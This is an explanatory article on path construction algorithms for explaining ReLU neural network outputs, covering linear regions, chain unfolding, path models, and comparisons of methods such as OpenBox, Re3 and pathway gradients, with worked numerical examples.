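# Path construction algorithms for consistent explanations of neural network outputs

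## What is an explanation path, and what should it be consistent with?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "fox", through thousands or millions of intermediate values. A path construction algorithm selects some of those values for a given input and uses only them to explain the output. The selected set is called an explanation path. Work on these algorithms took shape in 2018, and most of it concerns image classifiers. Researchers often prefer paths that are consistent, meaning either that the path agrees with the network's output or that similar inputs receive similar paths, and a path can have one of these properties without the other.

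### Layers, ReLU and linear regions

The networks discussed here are stacks of layers. The input layer holds raw numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Every value in a later layer starts as a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, plus a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. A value computed in a layer between the input and the output is a hidden unit (called a "neuron" in several of the papers).

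A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so if the layers only computed weighted sums, a single layer could replace the whole stack. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network prevents this by applying $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ after each hidden layer, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero.

The last layer of a classifier holds one number per class, called the class score, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 3 for fox, 1 for husky and 0 for bell pepper become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

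A hidden unit is active for an input if its value before the ReLU is positive. The list of which units are active is the input's activation pattern. For an active unit the ReLU changes nothing, and for an inactive one it amounts to multiplying by zero. So among inputs with the same pattern the ReLU steps are just fixed multiplications by one or zero, and the network reduces to one linear function plus a constant. With two hidden layers it has the form

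$$f(x) = W^{(3)}D^{(2)}W^{(2)}D^{(1)}W^{(1)}x + \text{constant},$$

where $W^{(i)}$ holds the $i$-th set of weights and $D^{(i)}$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each active unit of hidden layer $i$ and a zero for each inactive one. The set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive this formula for any number of layers and describe the regions as convex blocks with flat sides that together fill the input space.

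They illustrate it with a toy network that has two inputs, two units in the first hidden layer and four in the second. Before the ReLU, the first-layer units have the values $z_1=(x_2-x_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. One of the second-layer units computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\tfrac14\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)-0.3$. Where both first-layer units are active, this is about $-0.53x_1+0.88x_2-0.3$. If $x_1+x_2$ becomes negative while $z_1$ stays positive, the $z_2$ unit switches off and the same second-layer unit computes about $-0.71x_1+0.71x_2-0.3$. Six hidden units allow 64 patterns of active and inactive units, but only 22 occur on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1.

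### Attribution maps

The usual way to explain a single prediction is an attribution map, which scores each input feature, such as a pixel, by how much it raised or lowered the output. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, describe attribution as assigning credit or blame to the input features.

The gradient gives one such map and takes little extra computation. It lists the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly. For a linear function these rates are the weights, so inside a linear region the gradient of a ReLU network is the weight vector of that region's function. At the input (0.2, 0.8), where both first-layer units are active, the second-layer unit above has gradient (−0.53, 0.88). Multiplying each rate by its feature's value gives −0.11 for the first feature, which lowers the unit's value slightly, and +0.71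 for the second, which raises it. Together with the constant −0.3, these add up to the unit's value, 0.30.

Two standard methods do this for whole classifiers. Saliency displays the gradient, and Input×Gradient multiplies it by the input. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* that the Saliency map equals the weights of the region's linear function, and the Input×Gradient map equals those weights times the input. Both maps therefore draw on every active unit in the network.

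A map of this kind falls short of an explanation. Zhang and colleagues remark that it is a mask laid over the input, and that the viewer supplies the reasoning ("it looked at the ears"). It also does not show which hidden units carried the effect. And a plausible-looking map may depend little on the network. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) cites several earlier studies in which popular methods produced the same map after the experimenters replaced the network's weights with random ones.

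### Paths, and why few units might explain more than all

Lim and colleagues define an explanation path as a set of hidden units, between the pixels and the score, that are connected through the network's weights. A path may include several units in one layer and need not cover every layer. In a network with three hidden layers, for example, one unit from the first and one from the third do not form a path because no weight joins them, but adding a unit from the second layer connects them into one. Keeping only the connections that run through the selected units gives a linear function of the input, called the path model, and an attribution map for those units.

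Researchers use the word "path" in different ways. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use "path" only for a single chain from input to output with one unit per layer, while Khakzar and colleagues call a union of such chains a "pathway". There are too many single chains to list. A network with 784 inputs and twelve hidden layers of 128 units, small by current standards, has about $10^{28}$ of them. Construction algorithms mostly select units instead and take whatever chains run through them.

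An explanation path leaves out some units, even though the network uses every active one, partly because a full explanation would be too large to read. Scoring every unit separately in VGG-16, an image classifier that many of these studies use, takes about 13 million numbers, according to Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. They instead scored channels, which are groups of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image. VGG-16 has about 4,000 channels, which is still too many to read. On average, they could keep only 13.5% of the channels, with their values rescaled, and still get the full network's predicted class for each image. This suggests that many of the other channels are redundant for that prediction, but it doesn't establish whether the network relied on the ones they kept.

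Another reason is that some active units raise the score of the predicted class while others lower it, and Lim and colleagues argue that an explanation which adds them all together conveys "mixed messages". They also use separate paths for separate parts of a picture. For one image of a fox, a path through one high-level unit picked out the eyes and a path through another picked out an ear, whereas a map from all the units would have merged the two.

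Selection can leave out part of how a network reaches its output. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier work on the image classifier InceptionV1, in which one unit detects cars. Wheels low in the picture and windows above them raise the unit's value, while the same features in the opposite positions lower it. A path that includes only what favours "car" could leave out the half of this computation that rejects wrongly arranged car parts.

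### Consistent with what?

Output consistency is agreement between what the selected units support and what the network outputs for the same input, whether or not that output is correct. Lim and colleagues show a photograph of a mantis that their classifier labelled "prison", apparently because the background resembled bars. An output-consistent path for that prediction has to contain units that raised the "prison" score, and the map from their path does highlight the background. A path that supported only "mantis" would misdescribe the network, even though it would fit the photograph. Wang and colleagues apply the same standard. Their procedure does not use the correct label, and the selected channels have to preserve the full network's prediction even when it is wrong.

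Cross-input consistency means that inputs the network treats alike have similar paths. If a network recognises two photographs of dogs in much the same way, their paths should overlap heavily, and the path for a photograph of a cat should look different. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) use this example in *NPC* and build a method on the idea. Checking an algorithm for cross-input consistency requires comparing more than one input, whereas output consistency can be checked on each input separately.

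The literature too often conflates consistency within a single explanation with consistency across inputs of the same class. In the main text of their paper, Lim and colleagues call an explanation inconsistent when it combines support for a class with evidence against it, which concerns one input and its output. In an appendix, they report that images of the same class tend to share frequently selected units, and they offer this too as evidence that their method is more consistent. The method may be more consistent in both senses, but the second does not follow from the first.

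A path made of all the hidden units reproduces every output exactly, because it is the whole network. As Xie and colleagues observe, such a path loses no information, but it cannot distinguish how the network decided between different inputs, because it is the same for all of them. Paths within a class are then identical, but their similarity is uninformative because paths from different classes are identical too. This can happen in practice, since the algorithm of Wang and colleagues returns all the channels when it finds no smaller selection that keeps the prediction.

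Conversely, paths can be consistent within a class yet have no connection to the scores the network computed. For example, an algorithm could pick a small connected set of units at random for each class and assign it to every image the network places in that class. All images classified as dogs would then share one path, and all those classified as cats would share a different one, but the units in the dog path might well lower the score for "dog".

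The set of all active units reproduces the output as well as the full set does, since inactive units contribute nothing, and it changes from input to input. It may even change too readily. Sudjianto and colleagues report a critical problem in networks with many more parameters than they need: some regions, within which all inputs have the same activation pattern, contain only one training example. Requiring identical patterns is a strict test, though, and Khakzar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the sets of active units overlapped considerably for inputs of one class. A useful path has to be coarse enough for two dogs to share most of it and fine enough to leave out what dogs and cats have in common.

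### From routing paths to pathwise explanation

Wang and colleagues presented their critical data routing paths in June 2018 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They wanted to interpret classifiers and to catch adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the predicted class. That November, *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) described critical paths in the higher layers that were almost exclusive to one class, and used them to cut a classifier down to a small network for a single class. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) modeled their method on software profilers, which record the route a program takes through its code. Their "effective paths" for different classes partly overlapped, and they also used these paths to detect adversarial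 images.

In November 2020, Sudjianto and colleagues published a method that used the mathematics of linear regions to "unwrap" ReLU networks into linear functions, with home lending as the case study. It used all the units and selected no paths. In March 2021, Khakzar and colleagues objected to the reasoning behind the early routing paths. They showed that a small set of units can reproduce the network's output while containing units that were inactive in the original run and became active only because the algorithm had removed others. They proposed choosing units by their contribution to the output instead. Xie and colleagues made a related choice in March 2022 for software testing, where they considered a set of test images thorough if it exercised many different paths.

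Lim and colleagues combined the two lines of work at the AISTATS conference in May 2024. Their pathwise explanation keeps the linear functions of unwrapping but builds them from a subset of the units, chosen because they support the class being explained. More recent work has partly returned to completeness. Liu and colleagues define a contribution for every chain, including those that lower the output, so that the contributions add up exactly to the change in output from a baseline input. Because $10^{28}$ chains are too many to list, they also search for the strongest few, but they rank them by absolute size, so a chain that lowers the output can come first.

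## How does a set of hidden units become a formula for the output?

To turn a path into a formula, Lim and colleagues rewrite the whole network as a sum with one term for every chain of hidden units that runs through all the layers. They then keep only the terms whose units all belong to the path. The full sum is exact, but dropping terms introduces error, so most questions about the resulting formula concern the omitted terms.

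### Unfolding the network into chains

For any number $z$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=z\,\phi(z)$, where the indicator $\phi(z)$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. These indicators are the ones and zeros on the diagonals of $D^{(1)}$ and $D^{(2)}$ in the linear-region formula above. A network with two hidden layers then computes

$$h^{(1)}_i = W^{(1)}_{i,*}x+b^{(1)}_i,\qquad h^{(2)}_j=\sum_i W^{(2)}_{j,i}\,h^{(1)}_i\phi(h^{(1)}_i)+b^{(2)}_j,\qquad f(x)=\sum_j W^{(3)}_{*,j}\,h^{(2)}_j\phi(h^{(2)}_j)+b^{(3)}.$$

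Here $h^{(1)}_i$ is the value of unit $i$ in the first hidden layer before the ReLU, $W^{(2)}_{j,i}$ is the weight from that unit to unit $j$ in the next layer, and a star stands for a whole row or column. Substituting each line into the next and multiplying out gives

$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j} W^{(3)}_{*,j}W^{(2)}_{j,i}\bigl(W^{(1)}_{i,*}x+b^{(1)}_i\bigr)\phi(h^{(1)}_i)\phi(h^{(2)}_j)\;+\;\sum_j W^{(3)}_{*,j}b^{(2)}_j\phi(h^{(2)}_j)\;+\;b^{(3)}.$$

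Lim and colleagues call this unfolding, and they write it out for any number of layers. Each pair $(i,j)$ in the double sum is a chain with one unit per hidden layer, and its term is zero unless both units are active. The single sum holds the biases of the second hidden layer, which are added after the first hidden layer, so each term depends on only one indicator.

Writing a network's output as a sum over chains of units predates pathwise explanation. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) gives each chain one term in the sum, which multiplies the input value where the chain starts, the product of the chain's weights, and an indicator that is 1 if all its units are active and 0 otherwise. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses the same expansion and points out that, of the weight product and the indicator, only the indicator depends on the input in plain feedforward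 and convolutional networks. In both papers a chain starts at a single input feature, whereas in Lim and colleagues' method it starts at a unit in the first hidden layer and includes all of that unit's input weights, so a single chain assigns a weight to every pixel.

A chain's linear formula is therefore the same for every input that activates its units, regardless of the other units' states. But a region's linear function holds only while every unit in the network keeps its state.

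Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, two units in the first hidden layer, one in the second, and one output $y$, where $y>0$ means the positive class. The following weights reproduce the formulas and values of their example:

$$h_1=-x_1+x_2,\quad h_2=x_1+x_2-4,\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)+2,\quad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3)-1.$$

At the input $(1,4)$ the hidden units have the values 3, 1 and 4, and $y=3$. There are two chains, one through $h_1$ and $h_3$ and the other through $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the unfolding is

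$$y=(-x_1+x_2)\,\phi(h_1)\phi(h_3)+(-x_1-x_2+4)\,\phi(h_2)\phi(h_3)+2\,\phi(h_3)-1.$$

At $(1,4)$ this is $3-1+2-1=3$. So $h_1$ pushes towards the positive class and $h_2$ pushes against it.

### From chains to path models

Lim and colleagues call a path one-way if it has at most one unit per layer and multi-way otherwise. A path is complete if it has at least one unit in every hidden layer and incomplete otherwise. In the worked network, $\{h_1,h_3\}$ is one-way and complete, $\{h_1,h_2,h_3\}$ is multi-way and complete, and $\{h_3\}$ is one-way and incomplete.

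A one-way complete path is a single chain. If it runs through units $i_1,\dots,i_N$ of the $N$ hidden layers, its weights and bias are

$$W^{\mathbf p}=W^{(N+1)}_{*,i_N}W^{(N)}_{i_N,i_{N-1}}\cdots W^{(2)}_{i_2,i_1}W^{(1)}_{i_1,*},\qquad b^{\mathbf p}=W^{(N+1)}_{*,i_N}W^{(N)}_{i_N,i_{N-1}}\cdots W^{(2)}_{i_2,i_1}b^{(1)}_{i_1},$$

and its path model is

$$f^{\mathbf p}(x)=\begin{cases}W^{\mathbf p}x+b^{\mathbf p} & \text{if every unit on the path is active,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

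For a multi-way complete path, Lim and colleagues define $W^{\mathbf p}$ and $b^{\mathbf p}$ as sums over all the one-way complete paths it contains. In the worked network, the path $\{h_1,h_2,h_3\}$ contains both chains. Their weights $(-1,+1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ sum to $(-2,0)$, so the path's model is $-2x_1+4$ wherever all three units are active.

Taken literally, this definition is unusable for a network of any size, because the number of chains in a path is the product of the numbers of selected units per layer. Three layers of 100 units already hold a million. Fortunately nobody has to list them. An entry of a matrix product is a sum over all the intermediate indices, so deleting the rows and columns of the unselected units deletes exactly the chains that run through those units. With $S_n$ for the selected units of layer $n$,

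$$W^{\mathbf p}=W^{(N+1)}[*,S_N]\;W^{(N)}[S_N,S_{N-1}]\cdots W^{(2)}[S_2,S_1]\;W^{(1)}[S_1,*],$$

and putting $b^{(1)}[S_1]$ in place of the last factor gives $b^{\mathbf p}$. Lim and colleagues define the sum rather than this product, but their pseudocode accumulates the weights in just this way, one layer at a time from the top.

Multiplying the matrices takes far less computation than going through the chains one by one. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and a path includes all 100 units in each of three hidden layers. For one class score, multiplying the matrices from the output end takes 98,400 multiplications, while going through the million chains takes about 786 million. Another layer of 100 units would add 10,000 multiplications to the matrix product and multiply the number of chains by 100.

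*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives a related argument for the set of all active units. Three active units in one layer and two in the next make six active chains, which correspond one to one to the chains of a smaller network with only those five hidden units and no ReLU. The same reasoning works for any selection of active units. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) explains that in a network without ReLUs, the sensitivity of the output to a unit is the summed weight of all chains from that unit to the output. Ordinary gradient software computes this sum without going through the chains one by one. In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) also avoid listing the chains when they compute a different quantity, the sum of the squared weight products of all chains. In a plain layered ReLU network without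 biases, one can square every weight, feed in an input of ones and read off the total.

However, the product gives only the total. If two chains inside a path have opposite effects, their weights cancel, and the cancellation is not visible in $W^{\mathbf p}$.

### When is a path model zero?

Lim and colleagues prove two propositions about path models. According to Proposition 1, the model of a one-way complete path is a term of the unfolding, and it is non-zero if and only if the path is active, meaning that all its units are active. Proposition 2 extends this to multi-way complete paths, whose model is a sum of terms of the unfolding. Both propositions are false without a further condition, given only in the appendix, that $W^{\mathbf p}x+b^{\mathbf p}$ is non-zero.

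For a single chain, the added condition hardly matters. The last factors of $W^{\mathbf p}x+b^{\mathbf p}$ combine into $W^{(1)}_{i_1,*}x+b^{(1)}_{i_1}$, the value of the chain's first-layer unit. This value is positive if the chain is active, so the term is zero only if the product of the weights above that unit is zero for every class.

A multi-way path can be active even when its path model is zero, because its chains can cancel. At the input $(2,4)$, all three hidden units of the worked network have the value 2, so the path $\{h_1,h_2,h_3\}$ is active. Its model is $-2\cdot 2+4=0$ because one chain contributes $+2$ and the other $-2$.

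In the multi-way case, the formula requires all the path's units to be active, so a single inactive unit makes the whole model zero. At $(0,1)$, $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is $-3$ and $h_3$ is 3. The chain through $h_1$ contributes $+1$ to the output, but the model of $\{h_1,h_2,h_3\}$ is zero because $h_2$ is inactive. In the proof of Proposition 2, Lim and colleagues handle this by using $\phi(z)+\phi(-z)=1$ to split each chain's term into cases by which other units are active (the identity fails at exactly $z=0$). The path model collects the case where all the path's units are active, and the remaining cases go into a leftover term. In effect, a multi-way path model equals the sum of its chains' contributions only if the path contains no inactive units.

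### Convolution, pooling and skip connections

The derivation so far assumes layers of weighted sums, but Lim and colleagues also apply it to VGG-16, which uses convolution and max-pooling. Convolution is a weighted sum. Max-pooling passes on the largest of a few neighbouring values, which for a given input is the same as multiplying that value by one and the others by zero. Gonon and colleagues count a chain as active through a max-pooling unit only if it arrives from the unit with the largest value, and they break ties with a fixed ordering.

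Residual networks such as ResNet-18 are more complicated because their skip connections add the input of a block of layers to its output. Lim and colleagues unfold these networks too and keep only the terms that contain an indicator for every hidden layer, which gives the same path formula as before. But a chain that takes a skip connection has no indicators for the layers it bypasses, so this definition excludes it from every complete path model, even though it contributes to the score.

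### Which biases does the path model omit?

A complete path model contains the first-layer biases of its selected units and no others. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) helps explain why, because it lets some chains in a network with biases start at a hidden unit instead of an input. A chain that starts in the second hidden layer never passes through the first, so it cannot be one of the chains of a complete path. The path $\{h_1,h_3\}$ therefore omits the output bias of $-1$ and the bias of $h_3$, which is 2, even though $h_3$ is on the path.

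Biases can contribute more to the output than the input does. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the output of a ReLU network is the gradient times the input, plus the sum of each bias times the output's gradient with respect to that bias. For the worked network at $(1,4)$, the input part is $-2$. The biases contribute $+4$ from $h_2$, $+2$ from $h_3$ and $-1$ from the output, for a total of $+5$, which brings the output to 3. Srinivas and Fleuret also report that in practical networks the running averages of normalisation layers, which act as biases, are often much larger than the explicit biases.

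The attribution map loses a little more information, because Lim and colleagues build it from $W^{\mathbf p}x$ and leave out $b^{\mathbf p}$. For the path $\{h_2,h_3\}$ at $(1,4)$, the map gives $-1$ to the first feature and $-4$ to the second, a total of $-5$, but the path contributes only $-1$ to the output. Choosing a different path does not fix this in general. As Srinivas and Fleuret observe, a linear function of $D$ features has $D+1$ parameters, so a map with $D$ scores cannot represent them all. The map can still rank the pixels by their effect within the path model, but its total is a poor measure of how much the path contributed.

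### Joining an incomplete path to the layers below it

The algorithm of Lim and colleagues works downwards from the last hidden layer, so an incomplete path covers some number of top layers and leaves the lower ones without a selection. The path is complete for the upper part of the network, which takes care of the formula there. For the lower part $f_1$, they use the linear function that the network computes around the given input $X$:

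$$W_1=\frac{d f_1}{dX},\qquad b_1=f_1(X)-W_1X.$$

Feeding $W_1x+b_1$ into the path model of the upper part yields one linear function of the pixels. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) obtains the constant by the same kind of subtraction and warns that the network must be in evaluation mode. During training, many networks use dropout, which switches off random units, so the subtraction would combine two passes over the same image that used different units.

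An incomplete path is selective only at the top, because $f_1$ uses all the active units of the lower layers. In the worked network, the path $\{h_3\}$ has the path model $-2x_1+6$ around $(1,4)$, where it equals 4. This model includes the biases of $h_2$ and $h_3$ and omits only the output bias. But it also brings back the opposing effect of $h_2$, which the path $\{h_1,h_3\}$ had left out, and so produces the mixed message that selection was supposed to avoid. An incomplete path is also more local than a complete one, because its formula changes whenever a lower unit that affects it switches on or off, whether or not that unit was selected.

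### Drop, freeze or mask?

Instead of leaving the terms of unselected units out of a sum, one can freeze the units, holding each at its value from the original run, or mask them, setting them to zero and running the network again. Khakzar and colleagues freeze them. The choice affects the result even for the small path $\{h_1,h_3\}$ at $(1,4)$, where $h_2$ is the only unit outside the path.

Dropping the term of $h_2$ leaves the path model $-x_1+x_2$, which equals 3. This matches the network's output only because the missing biases would have added 1 and the missing chain through $h_2$ would have subtracted 1. Freezing $h_2$ at its original output of 1 gives $h_3=3-1+2=4$ and $y=3$, as in the original run. This match isn't evidence for the path, because freezing changes nothing at the original input, whichever units the path contains. Masking $h_2$ raises $h_3$ to 5 and $y$ to 4, because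 it removes the unit's contribution against the positive class.

All three treatments give the gradient $(-1,+1)$ at this input, but they may differ at others. At $(4,5)$ the values are $h_1=1$, $h_2=5$ and $h_3=-2$, so $h_3$ is inactive and $y=-1$. Masking $h_2$ raises $h_3$ to 3, which makes it active, and the predicted class changes to positive.

| Treatment of $h_2$ | Value at (1, 4) | Gradient at (1, 4) | Value at (4, 5) | Gradient at (4, 5) |
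|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop its term | 3 | (−1, +1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Freeze it | 3 | (−1, +1) | −1 | (0, 0) |
| Mask it | 4 | (−1, +1) | 2 | (−1, +1) |

In the masked network at $(4,5)$, $h_3$ takes part only because the masking switched it on. Khakzar and colleagues found this problem in the early routing paths. Freezing prevents it because it leaves every unit's value, and so the whole activation pattern, unchanged.

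### Local linearity and the pathway gradient

Khakzar and colleagues prove that if every unit on a path is active and the rest are frozen, the frozen network is exactly linear within some ball of positive radius around the input. They build on *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019), by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. A network stays linear until some unit switches on or off. For a unit with value $z$ before the ReLU, the distance from the input to the switching boundary is $|z|/\lVert\nabla_x z\rVert$, and the radius of the ball is the smallest of these distances. The radius is positive because units on the path have $z>0$ and frozen units cannot switch.

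In the worked network, the point $(1,4)$ is about 2.12 from the boundary of $h_1$, 0.71 from that of $h_2$ and 2 from that of $h_3$. The full network is therefore linear within a radius of 0.71 around the point. Freezing $h_2$ removes its boundary and increases the distance to the boundary of $h_3$ to 2.83, so the radius triples to 2.12.

The theorem guarantees only that the radius is positive. By the same formula, the full network also has a positive radius unless some unit sits exactly at its boundary. Freezing does not always enlarge the ball, because it changes the gradients of the units higher up. If a frozen unit used to cancel part of a higher unit's gradient, the higher unit's boundary can move closer.

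Khakzar and colleagues also write the linear function incorrectly, as the gradient times the input plus only the output bias. This omits the hidden layers' biases, so at $(1,4)$ it would give $-3$ for the full worked network instead of 3. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, because they compute the distances with the constant obtained by subtraction.

Khakzar and colleagues then take the gradient of the frozen network with respect to the input as an attribution map, which they call the "pathway gradient". For a complete path of active units in a network without skip connections, this gradient equals the row of $W^{\mathbf p}$ for the chosen class, because frozen units pass on no gradient and only the chains through selected units remain. Given the same units, the two methods therefore compute the same weights. Khakzar and colleagues display these weights, $(-1,+1)$ in the example, while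 Lim and colleagues multiply them by the input and display $(-1,+4)$.

The methods can give different results when a selection includes no units from one of the layers. Khakzar and colleagues rank units across the whole network instead of layer by layer, so their ranking rule alone does not guarantee a unit in every layer. If one layer has none, every chain is broken and the pathway gradient is zero. Lim and colleagues would still get a map as long as the selected units form a path in the top layers, because their method keeps all the active units in the layers below.

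## Why not explain the output with all the active units?

A path model leaves out part of what the network computed, and the path alone doesn't show how much that part mattered. Using every active unit avoids this because it gives the linear function of the input's region, which equals the network's output for every input in that region. The activation pattern also determines the full formula, so two analysts explaining the same prediction get the same weights, whereas a path depends on how many units per layer the analyst allows and on the rule for ranking them. Anyone can test the formula by changing the input. If a pixel's weight is 0.2, raising the pixel by one raises the score by 0.2, provided no unit switches on or off.

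### The linear classifier of a region

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu et al., 2018) presents OpenBox, a method that computes this function. It works on any network whose activation functions are made of straight pieces. On each piece, the activation function multiplies a unit's value by a fixed slope and adds a fixed intercept. ReLU has two pieces, with slopes of 0 and 1 and intercepts of 0.

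The derivation goes one layer at a time. The input determines which piece each unit of layer $n$ is on, and so the slopes $r^{(n)}$ and intercepts $t^{(n)}$ of that layer. The values in the next layer are then

$$h^{(n+1)}=W^{(n+1)}\bigl(r^{(n)}\circ h^{(n)}+t^{(n)}\bigr)+b^{(n+1)},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. This is a linear function of $h^{(n)}$ plus a constant. Substituting each layer into the next, from the pixels to the output, gives

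$$F(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat W x+\hat b).$$

For a ReLU network, $\hat W$ is the product of the weight matrices and zero-one matrices in the linear-region formula. Chu and colleagues call row $i$ of $\hat W$ the "decision features" of class $i$. A row can be misleading on its own, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, a pixel that raises every score equally can have a large weight in every row but no effect on the prediction.

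The same substitution gives the shape of the region. While the lower units stay on their pieces, each unit's value is linear in the input, so the unit stays on its own piece as long as a linear inequality holds. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities. In the worked network at $(1,4)$, the full function is $y=-2x_1+5$, and it holds wherever $x_2>x_1$, $x_1+x_2>4$ and $x_1<3$. Chu and colleagues use the weights in $\hat W$ to explain the prediction within the region and the weights in the inequalities to explain why the input belongs to that region.

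A network with $N$ ReLU units could have up to $2^N$ regions, but OpenBox computes classifiers only for the activation patterns it finds in the training data. It adds more later if new inputs produce other patterns.

The unwrapping method of Sudjianto and colleagues uses the same formula for ReLU networks and adds tools for finding and merging unreliable regions. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) extend the method to graph networks, which pass values along the links between data points. They flatten the data into one long vector and write the shared weights as one large matrix, so the same derivation applies. The derivation fails for layers that multiply two computed values, which some networks for sequences contain. Even with the activation pattern fixed, such a layer computes a product of two linear functions, so a feature no longer has a single weight.

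### Exact and consistent in what sense?

Chu and colleagues call an explanation exact if it is mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent if similar inputs receive similar explanations. Exactness is thus a strict form of output consistency, while their second requirement is cross-input consistency. They establish exactness for every input, but only a weaker form of consistency, which they call "group-wise", where inputs in the same region share one linear classifier. Similar inputs on opposite sides of a region boundary are not guaranteed to receive similar explanations.

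Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. Their experiments used small greyscale pictures of clothing. One network with ten hidden units distinguished ankle boots from bags, and another, also with ten hidden units, distinguished coats from pullovers. Because LIME was so slow, they sampled 600 test images per task.

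OpenBox reproduced the network's prediction on every image. It only rearranges the network's own arithmetic, so a mismatch would have meant a mistake in the algebra or the code. LIME's predictions were far off for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

In the more informative consistency test, Chu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the weights for each image and those for its nearest neighbour, which is 1 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction. LIME scored lower than OpenBox throughout. OpenBox scored 1 on about half of the images, so the other half had nearest neighbours with different weights, even in a network with ten hidden units.

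Chu and colleagues also set the most heavily weighted pixels to zero and ran the network again. Zeroing the pixels picked by OpenBox changed the predicted probability more and flipped more labels than zeroing those picked by LIME, which is evidence that OpenBox's weights reflect what the network responds to. However, this test used networks trained with sparse, non-negative weights. In the coat-and-pullover network, a single region contained 98% of the training images, so the network was nearly a single linear classifier. The result may not carry over to networks with many regions.

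*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning), a method that applies the formula to one input at a time. Re3 runs the network once, computes the linear function of the input's region, and reports each weight times its feature's value, as Input×Gradient does. Chu and colleagues also give the formula for a single input, and their OpenBox visits only regions that contain data, so the paper is unfair to OpenBox when it contrasts the two methods and describes OpenBox as enumerating every region.

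Barua and colleagues tested Re3 on five tabular datasets, ranging from 150 iris flowers to 253,680 health survey responses. Their networks had one to three hidden layers and at most 28 hidden units. Re3 reproduced every prediction. They also explained the same 15 test inputs 50 times with different random seeds and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. Re3 had a rank correlation of 1.00 on every dataset. LIME's average ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. The average for SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect over many combinations of present and masked features, ranged from 0.51 to 0.94.

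Re3 uses no random numbers, so its perfect stability score was guaranteed. Getting the same explanation twice is useful when debugging a model, but the score only measures repeated explanations of one input. Two almost identical inputs could still get very different explanations.

The feature rankings, averaged over the test inputs, were often similar across methods. For the three-layer networks, Re3's ranking had a correlation of 0.75 to 1.00 with SHAP's and 0.48 to 1.00 with LIME's.

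Barua and colleagues also claim exact contributions to the predicted probability, but only the contributions to the raw scores are exact, and only together with the constant. They get the probability contributions by multiplying the score contributions by the slope of the softmax function at the input. Softmax is curved, so the slope is accurate only for small changes, and the contributions need not add up to the probability. With two classes and a predicted probability of 0.99, the slope is about 0.01, so every contribution looks tiny, even that of a feature that decided the outcome.

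### Do all the units together give a mixed message?

Lim and colleagues accept that the full model is exact but object that it combines conflicting explanations. In the worked network at $(1,4)$, the weights of the two opposing chains add up to $(-2,0)$, so $x_2$ appears irrelevant to the prediction even though both first-layer units depend on it. They would explain the positive prediction with only the path through $h_1$, whose weights are $(-1,+1)$, so $x_2$ counts in favour of the prediction.

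They support this by claiming that the path through $h_2$, with the remaining constant of 1 added, classifies the same point as negative. But their numbers give $-1-4+4+1=0$, which is exactly on the boundary between the classes. Masking $h_1$ and running the network again also gives 0. The objection still holds despite this error, because the path through $h_2$ lowers the score by 1, so the two paths have opposite effects.

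A mixed message is less clearly a fault. The unit $h_2$ was active and lowered the score from 4 to 3, so an explanation without it accounts for a score of 4, which the network never produced. If a classifier scores "fox" only slightly above "husky", the evidence for "husky" is part of why the margin is narrow. Barua and colleagues found conflicting evidence of this kind in a network that classifies irises. In one region, which contained flowers of two species, the petal measurements contributed negatively for one species and positively for the other. The researchers treat such conflicts as a sign of where the model is uncertain.

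The weight of zero for $x_2$ also correctly describes the effect of small changes. Raising $x_2$ from 4 to 5 raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ by one each, but the two effects cancel and $y$ stays at 3. The path through $h_1$ wrongly predicts that $y$ will increase by one. The full model is therefore more useful for deciding which feature to adjust.

The full weights can be misleading for larger changes. Lowering $x_2$ from 4 to 3 leaves $y$ at 3, but $h_2$ switches off when $x_2$ reaches 3. Lowering $x_2$ further, from 3 to 1, reduces $y$ from 3 to 1, as the path's weights predict. So $x_2$ affects the output even though its weight in $(-2,0)$ is 0.

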